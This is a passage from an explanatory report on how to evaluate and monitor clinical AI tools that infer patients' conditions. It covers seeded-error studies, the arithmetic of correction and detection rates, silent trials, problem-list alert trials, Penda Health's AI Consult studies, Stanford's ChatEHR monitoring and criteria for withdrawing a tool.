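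Usability questionnaires can show whether clinicians understand the labels and will tolerate the extra work. This matters because clinicians won't correct errors in a tool they avoid. But they can like a tool and still miss its errors, as most of the physicians in Biro's simulation did.

Trust questionnaires are hard to interpret because high trust is desirable only when the software is right. It's more useful to ask doctors how confident they are in each inference they accept. If they are as confident in the false inferences as in the true ones, the display isn't helping them tell the two apart.

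Developers can also test the screen with simulated users. In *SimClinician*, Cenacchi, Cao and Richards (2025) ran 480,000 simulated reviews in which programmed psychologists accepted, changed or deferred an AI system's mental health assessments. A confirmation step raised acceptance by 23%. That result depends on the rules the team wrote for the simulated psychologists, so it is weak evidence of how real ones would behave. Simulation is better suited to finding buttons that don't work and actions that the software fails to log.

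### What the correction rate leaves out

Once clinicians are using a tool, the easiest figure to collect is the correction rate, the share of displayed inferences that they change. It depends on three other quantities:

- *e* is the share of displayed inferences that are wrong, which equals 1 minus the positive predictive value.
- *d* is the detection rate, the share of wrong inferences that reviewers notice and correct.
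- *f* is the share of correct inferences that reviewers wrongly change.

Reviewers change *ed* of the inferences for good reason and (1 − *e*)*f* by mistake, so:

correction rate = *ed* + (1 − *e*)*f*

The errors left after review are the ones reviewers missed plus the ones they introduced. If they fix every detected error properly:

remaining errors = *e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

Suppose two tools each display 1,000 inferences, and reviewers wrongly change 1% of the correct ones.

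| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of inferences that are wrong (*e*) | 5% | 2.2% |
| Detection rate (*d*) | 40% | 90% |
| Errors before review | 50 | 22 |
| Errors corrected | 20 | about 20 |
| Correct inferences changed by mistake | about 10 | about 10 |
| Total changed | about 30 | about 30 |
| Errors after review | about 40 | about 12 |

Both tools have a correction rate of about 3%, but Tool A leaves more than three times as many errors uncorrected as the other. A correction rate alone, including the low one in Color Health's study, therefore can't show that a tool is safe.

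Review can also make a list worse. If the doctors using Tool B caught only 40% of its errors, they would correct about 9 and introduce about 10, leaving 23 errors instead of the original 22. Review reduces the number of errors only if *ed* is greater than (1 − *e*)*f*. As the software becomes more accurate, reviewers have fewer errors to catch and more correct entries they could wrongly change, so *f* matters more.

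These formulas count every error equally and leave out conditions that the software missed. They also treat every detected error as corrected. A doctor who changes a false diagnosis of heart failure to "resolved" has noticed a problem, but the list still wrongly shows that the patient once had heart failure.

### Why and how to plant errors

To measure *d*, a team has to know which inferences are wrong, and naturally occurring errors may be too rare to provide enough examples. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports six omissions and one fabrication in an audit of 50 AI-written drafts. The fabrication was a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed it and the least experienced did not, but one error is not enough to estimate a detection rate.

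A seeded-error study solves this by placing known mistakes in the software's output. They should resemble the mistakes the software made when the team tested it on its own. For the invented patient's tool, one would be the false diagnosis of heart failure. Another could give the wrong reason for a real event, as an AI summary did in *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*. It stated that a doctor had increased a patient's metformin because of worsening diabetes control, but the record showed that the patient had tolerated the starting dose and had not yet had a repeat HbA1c test.

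Some seeded errors should be missed conditions, such as cirrhosis left off the list. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (2026) describes missing information as the main problem with AI summaries of notes and as harder to detect than invented information. However, Fox and colleagues point out that the physicians in Biro's simulation caught omissions about as often as factual errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each. That simulation had twenty physicians reviewing short messages, so it can't show whether the same is true for long records, which is a good reason to measure missed conditions separately.

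Convincing omissions are hard to create. When Fox and colleagues tried to remove every trace of a fact from a note, only 71 of 126 attempts passed their checks. Most of the rest failed because the fact still appeared somewhere or the note no longer read naturally. If the study team deletes cirrhosis from the invented patient's list but leaves "furosemide for ascites due to cirrhosis" under another entry, it is testing an easier error than it intended.

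Clinicians should grade the severity of each seeded error before the study begins. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, physicians used a scale from 0 to 5 for the harm an error could cause if nobody corrected it. A written grading guide probably helps. When two AI models graded severity without a guide, they agreed only slightly more than chance would predict (kappa 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Fox and colleagues then wrote a guide, and a pair of models using it reached 0.66. The models and the facts they graded had also changed, so the guide may account for only part of the improvement.

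### A study for the invented patient's tool

Suppose each doctor reviews ten patients, each with a list of twelve inferred conditions. At a realistic error rate of 5%, six of the 120 inferences she sees will be wrong. Some lists should contain no errors and others two, so that she can't learn to expect one in each list. Putting an error in every list would require fewer doctors, but it would also make them unusually suspicious.

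The doctor has eight minutes per patient and a clinical task to finish, such as deciding how to treat high blood pressure. She can search the whole record, where the liver clinic's letter is one document among dozens. The team tells her, as it should tell any user, that the software makes mistakes, but not how many or where. The records are invented or anonymized, so no patient is harmed if she misses an error, and the team explains the seeded errors afterward.

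The study also needs correct versions of the same cases, because a doctor who rejects nearly everything will catch nearly every error. One of Fox's judges flagged 40% of the notes that had an omission, but it also flagged 32% of the complete notes, so the first figure alone would overstate its ability to detect omissions. *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (2026) gives a model credit only if it judges both notes in a pair correctly, the one with the error and the one without. For the invented patient, the correct version would describe a woman with the same prescription and peptide result whose echocardiogram confirms heart failure. A doctor who saw both versions might recognize the second, so different doctors should review each.

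The team then assigns doctors at random to one of four arms, the same four kinds of support as in the email and sparrow studies:

| Arm | What the doctor sees for the invented patient | What the arm adds to the study |
|---|---|---|
| No tool | The record alone | The mistakes doctors make without help |
| Fixed recommendation | "Consider starting an ACE inhibitor" | The effect of advice without its premise |
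| View-only list | Heart failure with its evidence, and the recommendation | The effect of seeing the inference |
| Editable list | The same screen with correction controls | The effect of being able to change it |

An arm with no tool is useful even though it contains no software errors to catch, because doctors also make mistakes without software. In the emergency department study, physicians who wrote their notes by hand left out the same items as the AI in 21 of 36 cases. Without that comparison, readers might have blamed the AI for omissions that doctors often make themselves, perhaps because the items were unimportant.

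Detection rates can't be compared across all four arms, because doctors who are given a fixed recommendation never see most of the inferences. Every doctor should therefore finish each case by writing down the patient's current conditions and treatment plan. The question has to be the same in every arm and should not mention heart failure, because that would give the error away.

The main outcome could be the share of patients for whom the doctor makes a potentially harmful decision, such as starting the ACE inhibitor. Graders who don't know which arm she was in would judge the decisions. The team should also report *d* and *f* for the two list arms, conditions missing from the doctor's final list, and the time she took. The study has to record both decisions and corrections, because a doctor could rightly dismiss the drug but wrongly leave heart failure on the list.

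### How much a small study can show

Suppose ten doctors use the editable list, with six seeded errors each, and catch 24 of the 60 errors, or 40%. The standard error is √(0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 60), or about 6.3 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval is roughly 28% to 52%.

The true uncertainty is greater because the 60 results are not independent. A careful doctor may catch all six errors she reviews, while a hurried one catches none. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the variance by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of errors per doctor and *ρ* measures how similar each doctor's results are to one another. With *m* = 6 and *ρ* = 0.2, the variance doubles and the interval widens to about 22% to 58%, so the team could not tell whether its doctors catch a quarter of errors or more than half.

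Comparing two arms takes more doctors. On the same assumptions, a study would need about 32 per arm to have an 80% chance of finding a rise in the detection rate from 40% to 60%. It would need fewer if each doctor used more than one version of the tool, on different patients, because she would partly serve as her own comparison. But habits from one version may carry over to the next.

If every doctor reviews the same six errors, the study might show only that doctors are good at catching those six. Rotating a larger set of errors among the doctors makes the result more general, and the analysis should account for some errors being harder to catch than others.

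### Running the software silently on live data

In a silent trial, which some hospitals call shadow mode, the software processes current patients' records as they arrive, but clinicians don't see the output, so it doesn't affect care. Silent trials can reveal problems that tests on old records miss. The model in *The silent trial* predicted obstructive hydronephrosis, a kidney swollen by a blockage, in infants. Its AUC fell from 0.90 in development to 0.50, no better than guessing, on current patients. The team found that the infants' ages, the side of the blocked kidney and the image format had changed. After the team corrected for these changes, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 in two further sets of silent-trial data.

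A silent trial still needs a reference standard. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes software that predicted how long children would stay in the hospital. It ran silently for six months and 1,052 admissions, and each child's actual length of stay was known at discharge. An inferred diagnosis is rarely confirmed so clearly, so reviewers have to establish the correct diagnoses for a sample of the live patients. Many teams seem to skip this step. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 silent evaluations published from 2015 to 2025. Nearly all reported technical measures such as AUC, but far fewer checked the output against what was clinically true at the site.

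*Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* (2026) reports that an NHS team ran chest X-ray software in shadow mode and used the results to configure the system and prepare its safety documents. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research‐Part 4* (2026) adds that American ethics boards must decide at this stage whether the software is legally a medical device, and that teams should check for bias across groups of patients. Teams also need a rule for emergencies, so that someone reviews the finding and tells the patient's doctors if the silent software detects a dangerous condition they appear to have missed.

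A silent trial can't measure *d* or *f* because clinicians don't see the tool's inferences. It does give a better estimate of *e*, which the team can combine with the seeded-error results. If Tool A's error rate were 8% on live patients instead of 5%, and the detection rate stayed at 40%, about 57 errors per 1,000 inferences would remain, up from 40. This is only a forecast, because clinicians may become more careful as errors become more common.

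The scoping review found no formal guidelines for silent trials. *Artificial Intelligence, in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025) introduced CANAIRI, a project that is now writing some. McCradden, who leads it, wants silent trials to become mandatory before hospitals adopt AI tools, according to the University of Adelaide's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*.

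### Reporting the first live use

After a successful silent trial, a hospital can let a small group of clinicians use the tool with real patients. DECIDE-AI is a guideline for reporting studies of this stage, when the software's output first affects care. Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues developed it with 151 experts from 18 countries and published it in *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems* (2022). The guideline has 17 AI-specific items and 10 that could apply to most studies.

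Several of the guideline's items suit an editable list well. Researchers should describe the software's version, its inputs, how it handles missing data and how its output looks to users. They should report significant errors, including how often they occurred, their apparent causes, their effects on patients and whether anyone could correct them. Because the guideline treats clinicians as study participants, researchers should also describe the clinicians' experience and training, and how their performance changed as they got used to the tool.

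Another item covers reporting how often users agreed with the software, why they departed from its advice and whether that advice changed their minds. Agreement has the same weakness as the correction rate, because doctors may agree with incorrect inferences as well as correct ones. A study of an editable list should report agreement separately for correct and incorrect inferences, although the guideline does not require this.

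Vasey and colleagues made comparison groups optional in their guideline, since small early studies can rarely show that a tool improves care. They also left out trust and interpretability because researchers have no accepted way to measure either. They caution that following the guideline does not prove that a study is good. A team could complete all 27 items and still have used a poor reference standard.

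DECIDE-AI's items leave some details of software built on a language model unspecified, such as the wording of the prompts. A newer guideline, TRIPOD-LLM (2025), covers studies that develop or evaluate language models in health care. Researchers following DECIDE-AI should still report every change to the system during a study, when it happened and whether results changed afterward. Replacing the language model or rewording its instructions would count as such a change, and either could alter which errors the doctors have to catch.

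## Trials in clinics and monitoring after launch

If a small group of clinicians has used an editable list safely, a larger trial can test whether it improves care. Trials in working clinics can measure five kinds of outcome:

- use, meaning whether clinicians open the tool and respond to it
- acceptance, the share of its suggestions that they adopt
- the accuracy of the resulting list
- clinical decisions, such as tests and prescriptions
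- patient outcomes, such as recovery, hospital admission or death

A tool can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. For example, when a doctor confirms the invented patient's false diagnosis of heart failure, the figures for use and acceptance rise, but the problem list becomes less accurate and the patient may get a drug she should avoid.

### Trials of problem-list suggestions

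In a randomized trial published in 2008, Meystre and Haug tested their note-reading program in an intensive care unit and a heart surgery unit. The program read every patient's documents but proposed problems only for patients in the intervention group. In intensive care, the proposals raised the problem list's sensitivity from about 9% to 41%. Sensitivity would have reached 77% if the list had included the proposals that clinicians had not acted on, so the program had found many real problems that nobody confirmed. Problems also reached the list sooner, in less than two days instead of about six. In the heart surgery unit, the proposals had no significant effect.

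In 2012, Wright's group reported a larger trial of its rules for 17 conditions. The group randomly assigned 28 primary care areas in one health network to receive alerts or not. Clinicians accepted 41.1% of about 17,000 alerts. Wright and colleagues later summarized the result as a 300% increase in additions of those conditions to the problem list.

Their 2023 trial tested the algorithms for twelve heart, lung and blood diseases at four American health systems, which used three different record systems. Each site randomly assigned its doctors, physician assistants and nurse practitioners to see the alerts or not. In the control group, the software logged each alert without showing it, so the team could count how often clinicians added the same conditions unprompted.

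Clinicians who saw the alerts added the missing condition in 63,777 of 288,832 cases (22.1%), compared with 6,881 of 298,817 (2.3%) in the control group. After adjustment for differences before the trial, clinicians with alerts added 4.6 times as many study conditions in total as the control group.

Two common conditions made up most of this increase. Hyperlipidemia (raised blood fats) accounted for 58% of the accepted suggestions and hypertension for 23%. Clinicians accepted 32.6% of the suggestions for hyperlipidemia but only 11.7% of those for heart failure. They may have been more careful with serious diagnoses, found the heart failure suggestions less convincing, or thought a cardiologist should add that diagnosis.

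Wright and colleagues did not check whether the added diagnoses were correct. They believe most were, but every 1% of accepted suggestions that were wrong would mean about 640 false diagnoses. The trial also studied only additions, so it can't show whether clinicians would use a similar tool to remove diagnoses that are wrong or out of date.

The four sites presented the alerts differently. At one, the alert interrupted outpatient visits and let the clinician add the condition directly. At another, it appeared only when a clinician was already working on the problem list. The team could not tell which features mattered because there were only four sites and they also differed in many other ways. One hospital stopped early because it was changing its record system.

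Acceptance was lower still at Ochsner Health in Louisiana. Shrestha, Del Vecchio and colleagues (2026), in *Inaugural University of Queensland-Ochsner Doctor of Medicine Program, Year 3 Scholarly Project*, audited 11 diagnostic alerts at an academic hospital and a community hospital from February to July 2025. Clinicians accepted 9.87% of 20,577 alerts, and the odds of acceptance were 42.5% lower at the community hospital.

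The audit was a medical student project, published as a short abstract that reports no check of the alerts' accuracy. Many of the alerts concerned abnormal blood results, such as low sodium or low potassium. A doctor may agree that the potassium is low, treat it that afternoon and see no reason to list it. Acceptance may have been low because doctors sensibly left such problems off the list, because the alerts were inaccurate, or because doctors dismissed alerts without reading them.

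These acceptance rates of 41%, 22% and 10% don't show that clinicians have become less willing to accept suggestions over time, because the conditions and settings differed. A higher rate also isn't necessarily better. After the 2023 trial, Vanderbilt University Medical Center, one of the four sites, set a goal of 30% acceptance for alerts that interrupt clinicians. A hospital could meet such a goal by improving its alerts or by getting clinicians to accept more false ones.

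### Why longer lists did not improve measured care

At one of the four sites, Mass General Brigham in Boston, Wright and colleagues also compared standard quality measures. Some measured clinical decisions, such as whether patients with coronary artery disease had a cholesterol test, and others were closer to patient outcomes, such as whether blood pressure was under control. None differed significantly between the groups after correction for the number of comparisons.

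Wright and colleagues offer several explanations. The first is that many patients still had gaps in their problem lists. The alerts led clinicians to add only about 20 more conditions for every 100 that were missing, which would dilute any benefit.

Dilution is a weak explanation for hyperlipidemia, though. Clinicians with alerts added about 29 more diagnoses per 100 missing, and the quality comparison covered almost 60,000 patients. In the control group, 84.3% of patients took a drug to lower their blood fats, compared with 84.4% in the intervention group. A simple calculation gives a 95% confidence interval for the difference of about −0.5 to 0.7 percentage points. If listing hyperlipidemia had caused even 5% of the newly listed patients to start a drug, the groups would have differed by about 1.5 points. (The calculation applies the acceptance rate from all four sites to this one and ignores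 similarities among each clinician's patients, so the true interval is somewhat wider.)

The one apparent benefit was among patients with coronary artery disease, 72.2% of whom took a lipid-lowering drug in the intervention group, compared with 66.9% in the control group. Chance explains this difference better than the alerts do, because the alerts led clinicians to list the disease for only about nine more patients in every 100 who lacked the entry. For the alerts to explain the difference, more than half of those nine would have had to start the drug because of the listing, which seems far too many.

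The team also suggests that the measures may not reflect the quality of care. They would have missed some benefits of a complete list, such as a warning that stops a doctor from giving an ACE inhibitor to a patient with ascites. This is a good reason to measure drug safety in the next trial, but not evidence that the alerts improved it in this one.

Finally, a longer problem list may have little effect on treatment. At this site, other decision support used the list together with laboratory results and other data, so it may already have recognized many of these patients. Clinicians also accepted relatively few of its recommendations.

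The algorithms' use of prescriptions as evidence may have weakened the link further. If software infers hyperlipidemia partly because a patient takes a statin, adding the diagnosis can't lead her doctor to start the drug. Suggestions are more likely to change treatment when they rest on other evidence, such as an abnormal test result that nobody followed up. A future trial could report results for those patients separately.

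### Recommendation tools in Kenyan clinics

The best evidence from live use of language models comes from Penda Health, a private network of 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who train for three years and then complete an internship, provide most of the care. Penda's tool, AI Consult, sends the notes from the current visit to GPT-4o and returns advice on diagnosis and treatment. This advice is closer to a fixed recommendation than to an editable list, because clinicians receive comments on their work but no separate list of inferred facts to correct.

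*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) examined the first version of the system, which clinicians opened by clicking a button. Clinicians used it in 46.8% of consultations between July and September 2024. A panel of Kenyan doctors reviewed 1,469 of these consultations, comparing the notes written before the advice, the advice and the final notes.

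The reviewers found potentially harmful advice in 115 visits (7.8%). In 67 of these, the advice appeared in the final notes, fully in 25 and partly in 42. In 118 visits, the tool reduced a risk already present in the clinician's first notes. The paper's abstract describes the risk as "fully mitigated" in all 118, but according to its results, the tool removed the risk fully in 67 and partly in 51. Follow-up reviews found no patient harmed by the advice.

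Clinicians thus appeared to adopt 58% of the harmful advice. Agweyu and colleagues contrast this with 22% for beneficial advice, which matches 118 of the 547 visits that began with a safety concern. In 362 visits, the tool gave helpful advice about an existing risk and the clinician did not act on it.

This alarming contrast may exaggerate how readily clinicians follow bad advice. In 62% of visits, they changed nothing after reading the tool's output. When the team looked again at the cases with major safety concerns, it found that most involved omissions by the tool, such as endorsing a wrong treatment that the clinician had already written down. A clinician who ignored the tool would leave that treatment in the notes and appear to have adopted the harmful advice, because the notes alone don't show whether the clinician agreed with it or just made no change. A clinician who ignored helpful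 advice would be counted as rejecting it.

An evidence link might have exposed some of the tool's errors. For example, the tool read "FGC" as "female genital circumcision" when the clinician meant "fair general condition". A screen showing the abbreviation next to the tool's interpretation would have made the mistake obvious.

Penda redesigned the tool to run automatically as clinicians filled in the record. A green signal meant no concerns, yellow meant advice they could choose to open, and red meant a warning they had to acknowledge. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of this second version at 15 of the same 16 clinics from January to April 2025. Penda gave the tool to about half of the clinicians, chosen at random, and the study covered almost 40,000 visits. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and employed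 several of its authors.

A panel of 108 physicians graded the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. During the main study period, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer errors in diagnosis, 13% fewer in treatment, 32% fewer in taking the patient's history and 10% fewer in choosing tests.

The graders saw only the clinicians' notes, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer ones. Part of the improvement may therefore reflect better documentation rather than better care. Two graders who read the same notes agreed only modestly on whether an error was present (kappa between 0.22 and 0.29). This disagreement adds noise but shouldn't favor either group.

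The tool missed many errors. Graders found a diagnostic error in 20.5% of visits where the tool's last diagnosis signal was green, and a treatment error in 33.6% of visits where its last treatment signal was green.

Patients reported similar results in both groups. In follow-up calls eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients whose clinician had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Only about 40% of patients answered the call. Whether patients seek care elsewhere after a visit can be a misleading measure of quality. Those who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to do so than those who had received only appropriate ones, perhaps because they got the drug they wanted.

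### A randomized trial with patient outcomes

A newer trial started at all 16 clinics on April 22, 2025, four days after Korom's study ended. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the second version of AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which meant that a patient returned with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned higher-level care or had a safety event such as a missed diagnosis. Doctors who did not know the patient's group judged each possible failure.

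Treatment failed in 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment probably reversed the direction of the difference because the two groups were spread unevenly among the clinics. One clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the control group, while another had 90 and 585. The results are compatible with a modest benefit or with none.

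The team designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%. Few primary care tools could achieve that, since most patients recover anyway. Simulations after the trial suggested that detecting modest differences in rare events such as hospital admission would take more than 100,000 patients.

Clinical decisions appeared to improve. In expert reviews of notes from 2,000 visits, clinicians with AI had 74% higher odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis and 71% higher odds of recording an appropriate treatment plan. The experts also examined 1,000 red alerts and rated 91.8% definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 of these visits, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts considered the clinician's response unjustified in 716. At least 289 of those 716 must have been partial acceptances, since full acceptances and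 refusals total only 427. Following only part of the advice can evidently leave an important part of the problem unsolved.

The three Penda studies took place in the same network, so they are not independent confirmations. Some clinicians in the last trial's control group had probably used an earlier version of the tool. Korom and colleagues found that clinicians with AI Consult gradually made fewer of the mistakes that triggered its first warnings. If the control clinicians had kept similar improvements from their earlier use, the trial would have underestimated the tool's benefit. All three studies also used GPT-4o, which newer models now outperform.

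*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in Nigeria that depended less on clinicians' notes. Health workers at two clinics drafted a care plan for each patient and could revise it after feedback from a language model. Physicians at the clinics examined and treated the same patients, then assessed the original and revised plans without knowing which was which. The study also used laboratory tests to check for common conditions. A trial of an editable list could use similar examinations and tests to establish which conditions patients have, including those missing from the record.

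### Why the trials can't show which design is better

The studies measured different outcomes in different kinds of care:

| Study | Use or acceptance | Accuracy of the list | Clinical decisions | Patient outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meystre and Haug, 2008 | Many correct proposals left unconfirmed | Sensitivity rose from 9% to 41% in intensive care | Not compared | Not compared |
| Wright's group, 2012 | 41.1% of alerts accepted | More entries, accuracy unknown | Not compared | Not compared |
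| Wright and colleagues, 2023 | 22.1% of suggestions accepted | More entries, accuracy unknown | No difference in tests or drugs at one site | No difference in blood pressure or cholesterol control at one site |
| Shrestha and colleagues, Ochsner | 9.87% of alerts accepted | Unknown | Not compared | Not compared |
| Agweyu and colleagues, safety review | Used in 46.8% of consultations | No list | Harmful advice in 67 final notes, existing risk reduced in 118 | No harm found, but no comparison group |
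| Korom and colleagues | Fewer visits ended with an unresolved red alert | No list | 16% fewer diagnostic and 13% fewer treatment errors | No significant difference |
| Agweyu and colleagues, randomized trial | 76.8% of red alerts followed at least partly | No list | Better-rated diagnoses and treatment plans | No significant difference |

None of the trials compared an editable list with a fixed recommendation. In every trial, the comparison group either had no tool or could not see its output. The results therefore don't establish that fixed recommendations improve decisions while editable inferences only lengthen lists.

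The tasks were also very different. The problem-list alerts mostly concerned long-term diseases that doctors may already have been treating. AI Consult reviewed care as it happened, mostly for infections and other acute illnesses, and clinicians could act on its advice before the patient left. This difference alone could explain why AI Consult had more effect on decisions.

The tools also did not fit either design exactly. The problem-list alerts were only the simplest kind of editable inference. AI Consult had no list to correct, but it ran again when clinicians changed their notes and could then withdraw its warning, as an editable tool should.

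A fair comparison would give two groups of clinicians the same software with different screens. One group would see only the recommendations, and the other would also see the inferred conditions, their evidence and the correction controls. Independent reviewers would then check samples of both groups' problem lists and prescriptions against the patients' full records.

Such a trial would be large but feasible. If clinicians made a potentially harmful decision in 4% of visits with fixed recommendations and 3% with an editable list, the trial would need about 5,300 visits per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Applying the Kenyan trial's allowance for similarity among each clinician's patients raises this to about 7,900 per group. A single busy network could provide that many visits in a few months.

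### Monitoring at Stanford

A trial covers one version of a tool for a limited period, and the software, the patients and the clinicians' habits all change afterward. Yet only 9% of the AI health tools registered with the FDA included a plan for surveillance after launch, according to a review cited in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025).

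Stanford Medicine's ChatEHR is an example of a regularly monitored system. It gives a language model access to a patient's record, through a chat window or through "automations" that each perform one fixed task. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) describes seven automations in routine use. One flags hospital patients who may be suitable for hospice care, and clinicians then agree or disagree with the suggestion. The suggestion resembles an inferred condition, although it concerns suitability for a service.

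Stanford monitors three aspects of each automation:

- System integrity covers whether the software runs properly. The team logs delays and errors, and periodically extracts some test patients' records again to see whether any data have gone missing or changed.
- Performance covers whether the output is right. The team compares it with answers that clinicians have agreed on, and collects clinicians' feedback during normal work.
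- Impact covers what happens next. For example, clinicians referred 20% of the patients whose suitability for hospice they had confirmed.

The first check would be very important for the invented patient. If a change to a hospital's document system stopped the liver clinic's letters from arriving, the software might infer heart failure in many patients who take furosemide for ascites. The model would not have changed, and clinicians would have no obvious sign that the letters were missing.

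Clinicians gave positive feedback on 81% of the hospice suggestions. Stanford adds such judgments to the reference answers it uses for later tests. This is an efficient way to collect more cases, but when clinicians accept a mistaken suggestion, the mistake becomes part of the reference answers. A hospital that copies the method should have someone else independently judge a sample of the cases.

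A hospital that relied on voluntary ratings of the chat window would not have known how often its summaries contained unsupported claims. About 5% of users gave feedback, and two-thirds of it was positive. For summaries of a patient's history, the most common medical task, 72.6% of the ratings were positive. Shah and colleagues took a 10% sample of conversations, broke the summaries into separate facts and compared each fact with the record. The 719 summaries contained an average of 2.33 unsupported claims, of which 1.60 contradicted the record and 0.73 had no basis in it. Half of the summaries had no more than one. Some of these claims were probably minor, and a summary with a small error can still be useful.

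### Auditing accepted and rejected inferences

For an editable list of inferences, the most important check is a random audit against the full chart. The audit should cover inferences that clinicians accepted, inferences they rejected, and some patients for whom the software inferred nothing. As with the answer key, reviewers should reach their own conclusions before seeing the software's.

Suppose clinicians respond to 1,000 inferences in a month, accepting 940 and rejecting 60. Reviewers examine all 60 rejected inferences and find that 45 were false. They also examine a random 200 of the accepted ones and find that six, or 3%, were false, which suggests about 28 false inferences among all 940. The clinicians therefore caught 45 of about 73 false inferences, a detection rate of about 62%.

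This estimate comes from real patients and real mistakes, so the hospital doesn't need to plant false diagnoses in anyone's record. But it is imprecise. With six errors in 200, the true share of false diagnoses among the accepted inferences could plausibly be anywhere from 1.1% to 6.4%, which puts the detection rate between about 43% and 81%. Combining several months would narrow the range. Even if reviewers find no errors in 100 accepted inferences, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%.

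Correction rates by clinician and by condition help a hospital decide where to look first. If doctors suddenly reject far more inferences of heart failure, the laboratory may have changed its peptide test, or a new clinic may have brought in more patients with liver disease. If one doctor confirms everything within seconds, someone should check a few of her confirmations. But a careful doctor can also have a low correction rate by chance. If she corrects 5% of inferences on average, she has about a 13% chance of correcting none of her next 40.

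Penda used a similar figure to change clinicians' behavior. Korom and colleagues call it the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the tool's final signal in any category was still red. Managers told clinicians how their rates compared with their colleagues', and local "peer champions" coached them each week. The rate fell from 35–40% to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% in the other group. The tool's measured benefits came mostly after this campaign started. In the first month, treatment errors were 4.3% lower with the tool, but the difference was not significant.

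Penda had reviewed the red alerts and judged them generally good, so it made sense to encourage clinicians to respond to them. The same method would be risky for an editable list, because a doctor could improve her figures by agreeing with the software when it is wrong. It would be safer to show her a few inferences that she confirmed but the audit found to be false, along with the evidence she missed.

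### After a model or data update

Stanford reruns its reference cases whenever a developer updates or withdraws a language model. Every hospital with an editable list of inferred conditions should do the same, and should also test whether corrections still change the recommendations. A new model might infer conditions more accurately but, unlike the old one, still base recommendations on a condition the doctor has rejected.

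A fixed set of cases eventually stops representing current patients, so *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) recommends that clinicians also review fresh cases. Its advice is for hospitals that use an LLM judge, which can change too, for example when its developer updates the underlying model. If the number of reported errors falls after an update, the hospital needs a set of cases labeled by clinicians to tell whether the clinical software has improved or the judge has become more lenient.

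Running the old and new versions silently on the same patients can save reviewers work. If the versions each make 1,000 inferences and disagree on 60, reviewers can concentrate on those 60 to see which version is better. They still need to check a random sample of the other 940, because both versions may make the same mistake.

Dolin and colleagues argue that monitors should test separately for changes in the data and for a fall in performance. If a practice takes over patients from a liver clinic, its data will change, but its software may still work well. Such a change should prompt an audit. Only an audit is likely to reveal that the meaning of prescriptions and test results has changed while the data look the same, for instance because doctors have started to use a heart failure drug for another disease.

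Hospitals also have to allow for false alarms. A team that tests 17 conditions every month at the usual 5% significance threshold makes 204 comparisons a year and should expect about ten to be significant by chance. It could use a stricter threshold for rare conditions with mild consequences, or repeat the audit before acting. For a condition that could lead to a dangerous prescription, it would be reasonable to suspend treatment advice during the second audit.

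### When to switch a feature off

A hospital should decide before launch what would make it withdraw a tool, because staff who have spent a year introducing it will be reluctant to withdraw it later. In the Kenyan trial, an independent safety board reviewed the results after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend changing, suspending or ending the trial.

*Towards a framework for evaluating the safety, acceptability and efficacy of AI* (2021) recommends a plan for safely removing a system that fails, endangers patients or consistently underperforms. The same plan should apply if technical support ends, for example because the developer goes out of business. For systems that keep learning and that nobody can monitor properly, the framework suggests "sunset" clauses, under which permission to use the system expires unless it passes a new evaluation.

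The criteria for the invented patient's tool might look like this. The numbers are only examples, and a hospital would set its own for each condition based on the harm a mistake could cause.

| What happens | What the hospital does |
|---|---|
| An inference may have contributed to a serious injury | Suspends that condition the same day and investigates |
| An audit finds that more than 5% of confirmed heart failure diagnoses are false | Stops treatment advice based on heart failure inferences and reviews recent confirmations |
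| Letters from outside hospitals stop arriving | Displays a warning and suspends inferences that depend on those letters |
| A rejected diagnosis still produces advice | Turns off the affected recommendations until the developer fixes them |
| A new model fails important cases that the old one passed | Keeps the old model |
| The developer ends support | Removes the tool by a set date |

It helps if staff can switch off the software's inferences for one condition at a time. If the software becomes unreliable at inferring heart failure, the practice shouldn't also lose a dependable search for unrecorded cirrhosis.

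Switching off a feature doesn't remove the diagnoses it has already helped to create. Staff need to find the entries that came from the faulty version, starting with those that affect current prescriptions, and ask clinicians to review them. They can do this only if each entry's history is recorded. Before switching off the tool, they should also check which drug warnings depend on unconfirmed inferences and have those inferences reviewed. If the software has inferred the invented patient's cirrhosis but no doctor has confirmed it, switching off the tool could remove the warning against prescribing her ACE inhibitors.
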